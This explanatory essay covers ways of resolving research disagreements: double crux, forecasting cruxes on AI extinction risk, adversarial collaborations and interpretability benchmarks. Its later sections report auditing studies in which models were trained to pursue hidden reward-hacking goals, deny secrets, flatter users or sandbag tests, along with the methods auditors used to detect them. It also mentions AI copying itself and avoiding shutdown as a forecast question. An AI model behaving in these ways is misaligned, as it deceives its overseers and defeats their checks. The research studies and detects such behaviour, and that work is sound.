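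Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers keep a map of their claims, sources, assumptions and tests. It would show whether each item came from a person or an AI system, who checked it and what depends on it. Before an important decision in the project, a named person would have to clear the outstanding checks or openly accept the risk. Lan and colleagues want a similar tracing system for published work, but researchers would start this map while doing the research. A short version could accompany the paper to show reviewers which statements still need attention.

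They also warn against counting agreement between several AI systems as independent evidence. If one system writes a synthesis from a mistaken summary, a second reviews it using the same summary, and a third cites the approved version, all three appear to agree on a claim that no one has tested. A map could make this visible, but a neat diagram can also make a weak argument look stronger, and a tick beside a claim may represent only a quick glance. Keeping the map up to date also takes time. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not tested the method and want studies comparing it with ordinary AI-assisted work.

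Past disputes can serve as tests for AI systems. Pearce and Song explained most of the conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's advice using information already in the two papers. Researchers could give an AI system two conflicting papers from a dispute that was resolved too recently for the resolution to be in its training data, and ask it why the results differ. If it regularly found the real cause, it would be doing the hardest part of a synthesis, and the people checking its work would know where to start.

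## How can researchers find the crux of a disagreement?

Researchers can find a crux by asking everyone in a disagreement what they would have to learn to change their minds. It helps to first find out what people in the field believe, because some may be arguing against a view that hardly anyone holds. Two people can look for a crux through a structured conversation called double crux. Larger groups can use probabilities to estimate how much the answer to a question would change each person's beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried both approaches on the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Its participants learned a good deal about why they disagreed, but their views moved only slightly closer together.

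### What do researchers think their colleagues believe?

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in natural language processing whether they agreed with a series of statements about their field, and what percentage of their colleagues they predicted would agree. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-written at least two papers for the field's main association in the previous three years. The results cover these 327, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

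| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Researchers should make more use of insights from fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
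| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Someone who argued in a 2022 paper that scaling was not enough would have been defending a view that most colleagues already held. People knew, however, that they were evenly divided on whether language models can understand language.

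Part of the gap on scaling may come from guesswork. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%, and the averages use the middle of each range. Random guesses would average 50%, so uncertainty alone pulls predictions towards the middle. Guesswork can't fully explain the result for insights from other fields, because only 11% of respondents chose the correct range of 80–100%, while random guessing would have put about 20% of them there. Respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

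The sample was not fully representative. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the association's members, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Some also objected that "on the wrong track" could mean either asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions, so two people who agree that explainability research is on the wrong track may want opposite changes.

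A later survey applied the same idea to the word "intelligence". *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 80% of respondents chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence, and students and senior researchers made similar choices. But about 56% of students considered the language models of the time intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not. The two groups seem to disagree more about whether the models meet the criteria than about the criteria themselves, unless they mean different things by "reasoning". Only about 45% of respondents thought that more of their peers would share their notion of intelligence than reject it, and another 35% were unsure.

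Surveys on interpretability are much smaller. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated the importance of research areas in AI reliability and security. The variance of their ratings, a measure of how widely the ratings differ, was 2.55 for "interpretability foundations" but only 0.55 for "validating and applying interpretability methods". This fits the split between ambitious and pragmatic researchers, who disagree more about the value of basic understanding than about testing and applying methods. But only eight people rated the importance of each area, so one or two unusual answers could account for much of the difference. A survey like Michael's would be easy to run in such a small field, and it could ask the two camps to predict each other's answers.

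### How does double crux work?

A survey can show how many people disagree, but it seldom shows what would change their minds. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux for this purpose. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. They look for one in five steps:

1. Agree to work out the answer together instead of trying to win.
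2. Replace vague words until both people accept the same concrete statement of the disagreement.
3. List the reasons for each person's view, and ask of each reason, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind?" Keep only those for which the answer is yes.
4. Look for a statement that matters to both people in this way.
5. Find out whether it is true. If that is too hard, treat it as the new disagreement and start again.

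The second step can take much of the conversation. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants agreed that "interpretability" means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Two people who use the word differently could spend an hour looking for a crux without noticing that they are answering different questions.

Suppose Maya wants her company to monitor a model for deception with a probe, and Tom opposes this. They agree to discuss whether the company should use one particular probe next year to select replies for human review. Maya thinks it should because the probe takes little compute and catches deceptive replies even when the model's written reasoning looks innocent. Tom thinks the written reasoning already reveals nearly all the deception, and that the probe will raise too many false alarms.

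Maya realises that she would want the probe even if it were expensive, so its cost is not a crux for her. Tom would still object if it raised few false alarms, because he expects it to add nothing. But he would support the probe if it caught many deceptive replies that people missed when they read the reasoning, and Maya would give it up if it caught none. They have found a double crux, which they can test by collecting known cases of deception and comparing the two methods.

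Most of the evidence that double crux works comes from people who use or teach it. CFAR described the basic concept as fairly settled but its execution as "somewhat in flux". In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels his account "Preliminary/tentative". *How much will you bet that there aren’t better strategies for resolving disagreement?* defends the technique by citing its author's experience and CFAR's, but that experience can't show whether an ordinary careful conversation would have done as well. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, by a sympathetic writer, reports that the technique had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, perhaps because it is hard to learn without many examples.

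Double crux would be straightforward to test. An organiser could randomly assign pairs of researchers to double crux or to an ordinary discussion of the same length, then ask independent judges whether each pair had found a question whose answer would change both people's minds. In the meantime, Dan from CFAR advises people to start with examples that suit the technique, where they care about the answer and can make progress by examining their own thinking and the other person's. He warns against applying it to disagreements in general.

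### How much would an answer change someone's mind?

In a double crux conversation, a reason either is a crux or isn't. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 FRI report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, measures how much of a crux a question is. Its first measure, value of information (VOI), estimates how much the answer would change one person's belief, taking into account how likely each answer is.

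Call the main question U and the possible crux C. The person estimates P(U), the probability that U happens, and P(C). They also estimate P(U|C), the probability that U happens if C does. The last number they need, the probability of U if C doesn't happen, follows from the other three. This formula reproduces the values in FRI's worked examples:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

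D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures the size of a change in belief from p to q on a logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. To put the result in context, they divide it by the VOI of learning the answer to U with certainty.

The table shows two of their examples, in which U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The last three rows follow from the others.

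| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U) if C happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U) if C doesn't happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two outcomes | 25% | 1% |
| Expected movement | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| VOI as a share of the maximum | About 5% | About 9.5% |

The concerned person's average estimate after learning the answer is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. This has to equal their starting estimate, because someone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. The expected movement counts rises and falls alike, so a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points give 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points. The sceptic expects to move by less than one point but would resolve a larger share of their uncertainty, because they have much less to begin with.

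Some dramatic events have no value of information. FRI's *adversarial collab*, the page with the study's data and code, gives the example of a participant called Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She put the chance of a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030 at 15%, but her 3% estimate would stay the same whether or not the attack happened.

The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), compares two people. It is the amount by which they disagree now, minus the amount by which they would expect to disagree after learning the answer:

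VOD = d(a, b) − [w × d(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × d(a₀, b₀)]

Here a and b are the two people's current forecasts, a₁ and b₁ are their forecasts if C happens, and a₀ and b₀ are their forecasts if it doesn't. The weight w is a probability for C based on both people's estimates. The distance d combines what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. A positive VOD means learning whether C happens should bring the two people's forecasts closer together, while a negative one means it should move them further apart.

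In one of FRI's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI enormously accelerated economic growth by 2030. If it didn't, Alice would say about 0.1% and Bob about 0.7%. They disagree so much about extinction because Alice gives this acceleration a 1% chance and Bob gives it a 44% chance. Learning whether it happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement, so this question is an almost perfect crux.

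### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that leaves the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

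The participants discussed their views on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising, and spent about an hour on each of four questions that the organisers had developed more carefully. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

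The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them explained that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the discussions, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed. (In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed.)

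Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement, one of which was that the groups had not engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. They found moderate evidence against this, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it.

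Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, some of the short-term questions should have been strong cruxes, but most were weak. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk if the answer turns out to be yes, followed by the estimate if it is no.

| By 2030 | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
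| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that an AI system can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the question about self-copying AI to narrow the gap between the groups the most. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, they expected the answer to narrow it from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Readers can't calculate this from the table, because its medians may come from different people. Participants didn't forecast what they would think after several surprising answers together, so researchers can't add up the effects of different cruxes.

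The groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about questions of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power. For each group, another crux was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Participants might just follow these people, but Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely take the change as a sign of important new evidence. In that case, the underlying crux is whatever would persuade the trusted people, and someone would have to ask them what it is.

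The sceptics also had little reason to expect their estimates to rise much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

There was substantial support for a third explanation, that the two groups had different expectations about the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at almost all economically important cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). When the organisers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a severe fall in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping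 the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will have these effects, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle that.

The last explanation was that the groups' worldviews differed beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but it is harder to test than the others because almost any disagreement that lasts through eight weeks of discussion could look like a difference in worldview.

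The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It is too early to score the two groups because nearly all the crux questions run until 2030. Some could resolve yes before then, but most can't resolve no until the deadline, so scoring only the early answers would favour whichever group had expected more to happen.

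A September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated short-term AI progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress, but it does not show who is right about extinction.

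### Would the method work better on machine learning?

FRI tested its method under difficult conditions, because it chose people who disagreed strongly and left out those with intermediate views, who might have changed their minds more. Each group had 11 people, so a few unusual participants could have affected which questions looked most important.

The main question was also much harder to test than most questions in machine learning. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability can hide. Its example is a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may have one. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on how many of those three have stars.

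Even a concrete crux can be ambiguous. For example, an AI system might "avoid shutdown" by renting computers from several companies and replacing any copy of itself that someone deletes, or it might have to break into secure data centres and hide there, which is much harder. Two forecasters who imagine different scenarios could give different probabilities without disagreeing about AI.

Disputes in interpretability are usually narrower, and researchers can often get an answer within months. In an invented example, Ana and Ben disagree about whether safety teams with a sparse autoencoder will find more hidden flaws in a large trial next year than teams with only the model's written output. Ana puts the probability at 70% and Ben puts it at 20%. They can run only one smaller experiment now, and they write down how each possible result would change their forecasts.

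| Experiment | Ana: yes / no | Ben: yes / no | Gap after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two autoencoders with different starting points learn mostly the same items? | 72% / 68% | 22% / 18% | 50 / 50 points |
| Do teams with an autoencoder win a small pilot of the trial? | 86% / 22% | 80% / 5% | 6 / 17 points |

If the researchers want to resolve this dispute and the two studies cost about the same, the pilot is the better choice because it would narrow their disagreement whatever the result. Comparing two autoencoders might make a good paper, but it would leave them disagreeing as much as before.

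The calculation relies on Ana and Ben predicting their own reactions correctly. If the pilot goes against Ben, he may decide that the hidden flaws were too easy to find. FRI's participants could face the same temptation in 2030, when they learn the answers to their crux questions. A written forecast will let other people see if someone changes their mind about what a result means, though it won't prevent the change.

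## Can rivals agree on an experiment that would decide between them?

Rivals can agree on an experiment, and psychologists have done so many times since the 1980s, but the result seldom makes either side give up its theory. More often, both sides learn where their claims hold. Neuroscientists ran the largest such experiment on two theories of consciousness. The results challenged both, but neither side gave up its theory. Interpretability researchers have mostly built shared tests instead, such as a benchmark for finding circuits or a model with a secret goal, and compared how well different methods do on them.

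### How an adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposed views design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The full protocol has six steps:

1. Each side makes a prediction that the other side expects to fail.
2. Both sides choose a neutral arbiter, who resolves arguments about the design and keeps the work moving.
3. They agree on the measurements, the analysis and the results that would count against each side.
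4. They register the plan by putting a dated copy in a public archive before anyone collects data.
5. People with no stake in the outcome collect and analyse the data.
6. Everyone publishes the results together, and each side adds its own comments.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the first explicit example of such a collaboration to 1988. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had got very different results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. They designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party, and found that much of the conflict came from a difference in procedure, as with the two scaling laws. In his instructions, Latham had explained to people why their assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez had simply told them what it was.

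The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed the method as an alternative to the usual critique, reply and rejoinder, and used it on his own work. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Kahneman's original questions could detect misery but were poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness, so he had found a real pattern but applied it to too many people.

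Agreeing on a measurement can take a lot of work. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked whether conservatives or political extremists hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. The adversaries listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity and rated each one. The only measure they all accepted was how far people change a political belief when they see evidence about it. The team then tested pairs of statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. In one pair, the first statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors.

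A moderator who had not helped to design the study analysed the data from 6,181 participants. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations. Extremists were also slightly more rigid on some measures. Bowes and colleagues concluded that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted. The adversaries had chosen not to set a minimum effect size, because they considered any exact threshold arbitrary and planned to judge the results together. Without a threshold, they can still disagree about whether such a small difference means that conservatives are more rigid or that the two groups are practically the same.

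### A test of two theories of consciousness

According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the cortex. The mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, so the Cogitate Consortium tested these claims about the brain instead.

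Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published a plan to test two rival theories of consciousness in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The theories' leading proponents helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

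The study had 256 participants. Researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 and magnetic fields from the brains of 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, which let the researchers separate brain activity related to the task from activity related to seeing. For the first two groups, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data, then tested the predictions on the rest.

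| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | IIT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | The front has to hold it | The back holds the most, and the front adds nothing | Both held the category (face or object); only the back reliably held the orientation; adding the front did not improve accuracy |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | The front has a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front had the first burst but not the second; some sites at the back stayed active, but information about orientation faded |
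| Which areas synchronise? | The front briefly synchronises with areas specialised for faces or objects | Early visual areas stay synchronised with those specialised areas | The registered measure supported neither theory |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. When a picture disappears, the person's experience changes, so according to the theory the front of the brain must register the change. None of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern. The analysis found this pattern in 10 electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. A later exploratory search found one electrode at the front with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted.

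IIT passed the agreed criteria for the second question, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long a picture lasted. Its main failure was that the sustained synchronisation it predicted did not appear. This failure is weaker evidence than the evidence against the workspace theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. An exploratory measure of connectivity found the brief link that the workspace theory predicted, but not the sustained one that IIT predicted.

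### How the theorists reacted

IIT's supporters wrote in their comments that the results corroborated their overall claim about the back of the brain. They blamed the failed prediction on the shortage of electrodes and suggested the areas might synchronise at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also objected that the consortium had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the change but say a stricter choice gave similar results.

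*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a preprint defending the workspace theory, counts the first burst of activity as one of several successful predictions. It argues that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because participants could clearly see every picture. This does limit what the study can show, but the objection would have carried more weight before the results were known. The theory's leaders had accepted the design, and the consortium chose clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failure on a weak signal.

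Other attempts may run into the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate adversarial collaboration called Intrepid, points out that every theory in such a study needs a prediction about the same experiment. A theory may have to borrow extra assumptions to produce one, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. The experiment may then test something peripheral to the theory.

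People outside the project were harsher. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature* and has a theory of his own, doubted that the project meaningfully tested the theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience. Another critic, Joel Snyder, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* makes a similar point about the prefrontal cortex and argues that the lesson about the measurements is more important.

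The consortium did not name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. The study took seven years from first plans to publication. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that testing a few theories at a time, in projects that take years and cost millions, is impractical because the field has more than two dozen. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, told The New York Times that the best hope was that "other people may change their minds". By that standard, the study's main audience is researchers who have not yet chosen a theory, and nobody has measured what they thought of it.

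Two more projects are trying to improve on this one. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, as described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Intrepid plans to use a statistical method specified in advance to combine the results of its experiments, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*. This addresses a gap Ferrante's team found in its own study, which had no formal way to weigh a theory's successes against its failures.

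### Do the participants change their minds?

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, by Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, is the main evidence on what it is like to take part in these projects. The three researchers contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, partly because they had to justify every choice of method. They most often reported no personal conflict. Most thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse.

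About 34% of respondents said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many in the last group said they had learned when each theory held. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their adversaries had not changed their minds enough. These accounts can't all be right unless projects with disappointed participants were less likely to reply.

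Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. This figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. People who had given up on a collaboration might have answered differently. Clark and Tetlock also took part in the study of political rigidity, so they have reasons to like the method.

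The three arbiters who replied could see what each team would have done without its opponents. They thought the teams would often have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory conclusions. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, so that she could not favour either side. Others negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads when tempers rose. Participants recommended choosing adversaries carefully, involving junior researchers with less to lose, and signing an agreement at the start to publish the results whatever they showed.

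### What if the rivals aren't ready for an experiment?

Some rivals don't yet know which experiment would decide between their views. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme that the conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience runs for them. Each collaboration begins with a debate and should end with a plan for resolving it that both sides accept.

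A team proposes a controversy, and the organisers publish the proposal so that anyone can comment or ask to join. The team then holds a three- or four-hour workshop, in which supporters of the competing theories debate and the audience helps look for experiments whose results they would predict differently. Afterwards, the organisers encourage the team to keep talking online and write a joint position paper, to which other researchers can reply.

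The organisers drew their conclusions from 15 teams over four years. Many teams found that the same result could support opposite theories. Some found that the two sides used words such as "representation" differently, and a few disputes largely disappeared once everyone used the same definitions. In most cases, though, the teams had to break the disputed word into more precise parts, and some disagreement remained. The organisers found online discussions over the following months much more valuable than a single long event, because people had time to think between conversations. These are the organisers' own assessments, but the method would suit arguments in interpretability about what a "feature" is.

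Other disputes may never have a decisive experiment. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, designed a template for these, in which an advocate defends a theory and a critic attacks it. The advocate and critic first agree on the theory's weak points and on what would count as an answer. The critic then has to state the theory in its strongest form and practise defending it, while the advocate corrects any mistakes. The critic develops objections only after this, and the advocate tries to answer them using ideas already published in the theory's defence.

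The collaboration succeeds if the advocate admits that the theory needs new ideas, or if the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has saved it. If the advocate can answer every objection easily, the critic has to find better ones, and the two have nothing to publish yet. Success doesn't require the advocate to abandon the theory or the critic to stop doubting it. However, these terms could tempt both people to present a routine answer as a discovery, so a neutral mediator, which the template makes optional, seems more necessary than the template suggests.

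McQueen and Müller developed the template from two projects of their own, in which they swapped roles. In one, they found that the theory McQueen was defending needed surprisingly many extra mathematical terms. The template could also suit the dispute over parameter decomposition. Shai, who suspected that the idea would work just as well with activations, would first have to explain and defend it to Sharkey's satisfaction. Sharkey would then have to find an argument that applies only to parameters or concede that the idea needs revision.

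### A benchmark for finding mechanisms

Researchers who disagree about theory can still compare methods on a benchmark. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks, four tasks and five models. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

In the circuit track, a method has to find the connections that matter most for a task. The benchmark keeps those connections, disrupts the rest of the network, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains:

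f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every connection disrupted. If the whole network scores 4, the fully disrupted one scores 0 and the circuit scores 3, then f is 0.75.

Large circuits usually do better than small ones, so the benchmark measures f at many sizes and combines the results into two scores. The first increases with f. The second measures how far f is from 1, because a circuit that outperforms the whole network doesn't describe it accurately. The invented numbers below show how the scores can disagree. They use simple averages, whereas the benchmark calculates areas under curves.

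| | f for a small circuit | f for a medium circuit | f for a large circuit | Average f (higher is better) | Average distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Method B | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.23 |

Method B is better at finding parts of the network that help with the task, while Method A more faithfully describes what the network does, including the parts that hurt its performance. If two teams had each reported only one score, they could have argued for years about which method was better.

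In the other track, a method must find where the model stores a proposed variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in tests of causal abstraction.

In the circuit track, the best methods either used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters or learned which connections to keep. In the variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn the directions to swap. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons, which agrees with AxBench and other tests in which SAEs did poorly on concepts that researchers had already named.

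The result is less surprising than it may seem, because distributed alignment search is trained to optimize almost exactly what the benchmark measures. Atticus Geiger helped create both the benchmark and the method, and other members of the benchmark team helped develop one of the leading circuit methods. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, and anyone can submit a method to the public leaderboard. But in an adversarial collaboration, supporters of SAEs would have had to accept the tasks beforehand. They might have refused, because this track supplies the concept, while Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts.

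### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden property and other teams try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports what seems to be the exercise Amodei described. Companies often train language models with a reward model, which scores their replies. The researchers invented 52 flaws in such reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and taught a language model about them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models instead of a list of habits.

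Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden goal. Those three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the goal.

Unlike the fourth team, the successful teams had both the training data and the parameters, and the data may have mattered more. To separate their effects, the organisers would need to give some teams only the data and others only the parameters. They would also need more than four teams, since one talented group could change the outcome.

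Later studies made the comparison more direct. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Tools that read activations helped in some cases, but the most effective technique overall was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. This doesn't require looking inside the model.

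*AuditBench* (2026) tested tools on a larger scale, using 56 models that had 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that did not examine the model's internals, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent, which either used them poorly or misread their output. A skilled person might get more out of the same tools, so the results depend on the investigator as well as the tools.

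In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second team tried to identify them. None of the second team's methods, including those that examined activations, reliably distinguished these models from honest ones. Methods based only on behaviour failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved honest models, so it could cause false alarms.

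In these games, methods that look inside a model have found hidden properties but have rarely beaten the best behavioural methods. This supports Potts, who prefers to rely on behavioural tests for now while investing in interpretability.

### What can a planted answer prove?

A test with a known answer may not resemble a real audit. Researchers can know what a model has learned if they force it to learn a particular circuit or goal, but the forcing may leave traces that a natural goal wouldn't. More realistic training leaves them unsure what the model has learned. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. A tool could therefore do well on the test because of how the behaviour was planted.

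The investigators also know that there is something to find, whereas in a real audit the model may have no hidden goal. A team that always reported one would do well in most games but be useless in practice. Organisers can reduce this problem by including ordinary models, as the sandbagging game did, and by penalising false alarms.

Researchers can also end up optimizing for the score itself. At a 2025 workshop, some teams competing on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark improved the circuit scores by combining existing methods. This is useful if the resulting circuits are more accurate, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the model better. On SAEBench, for example, frozen SAEs matched trained ones on one test. Keeping some test cases secret makes it harder to tune a method to them, but doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

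Auditing games have an advantage over benchmarks because a new opponent can plant a new behaviour in every round, while a benchmark's tasks stay the same until somebody replaces them. However, neither requires rivals to say beforehand what would change their minds, so someone who dislikes the result can still call the test irrelevant.

### What would a collaboration on interpretability look like?

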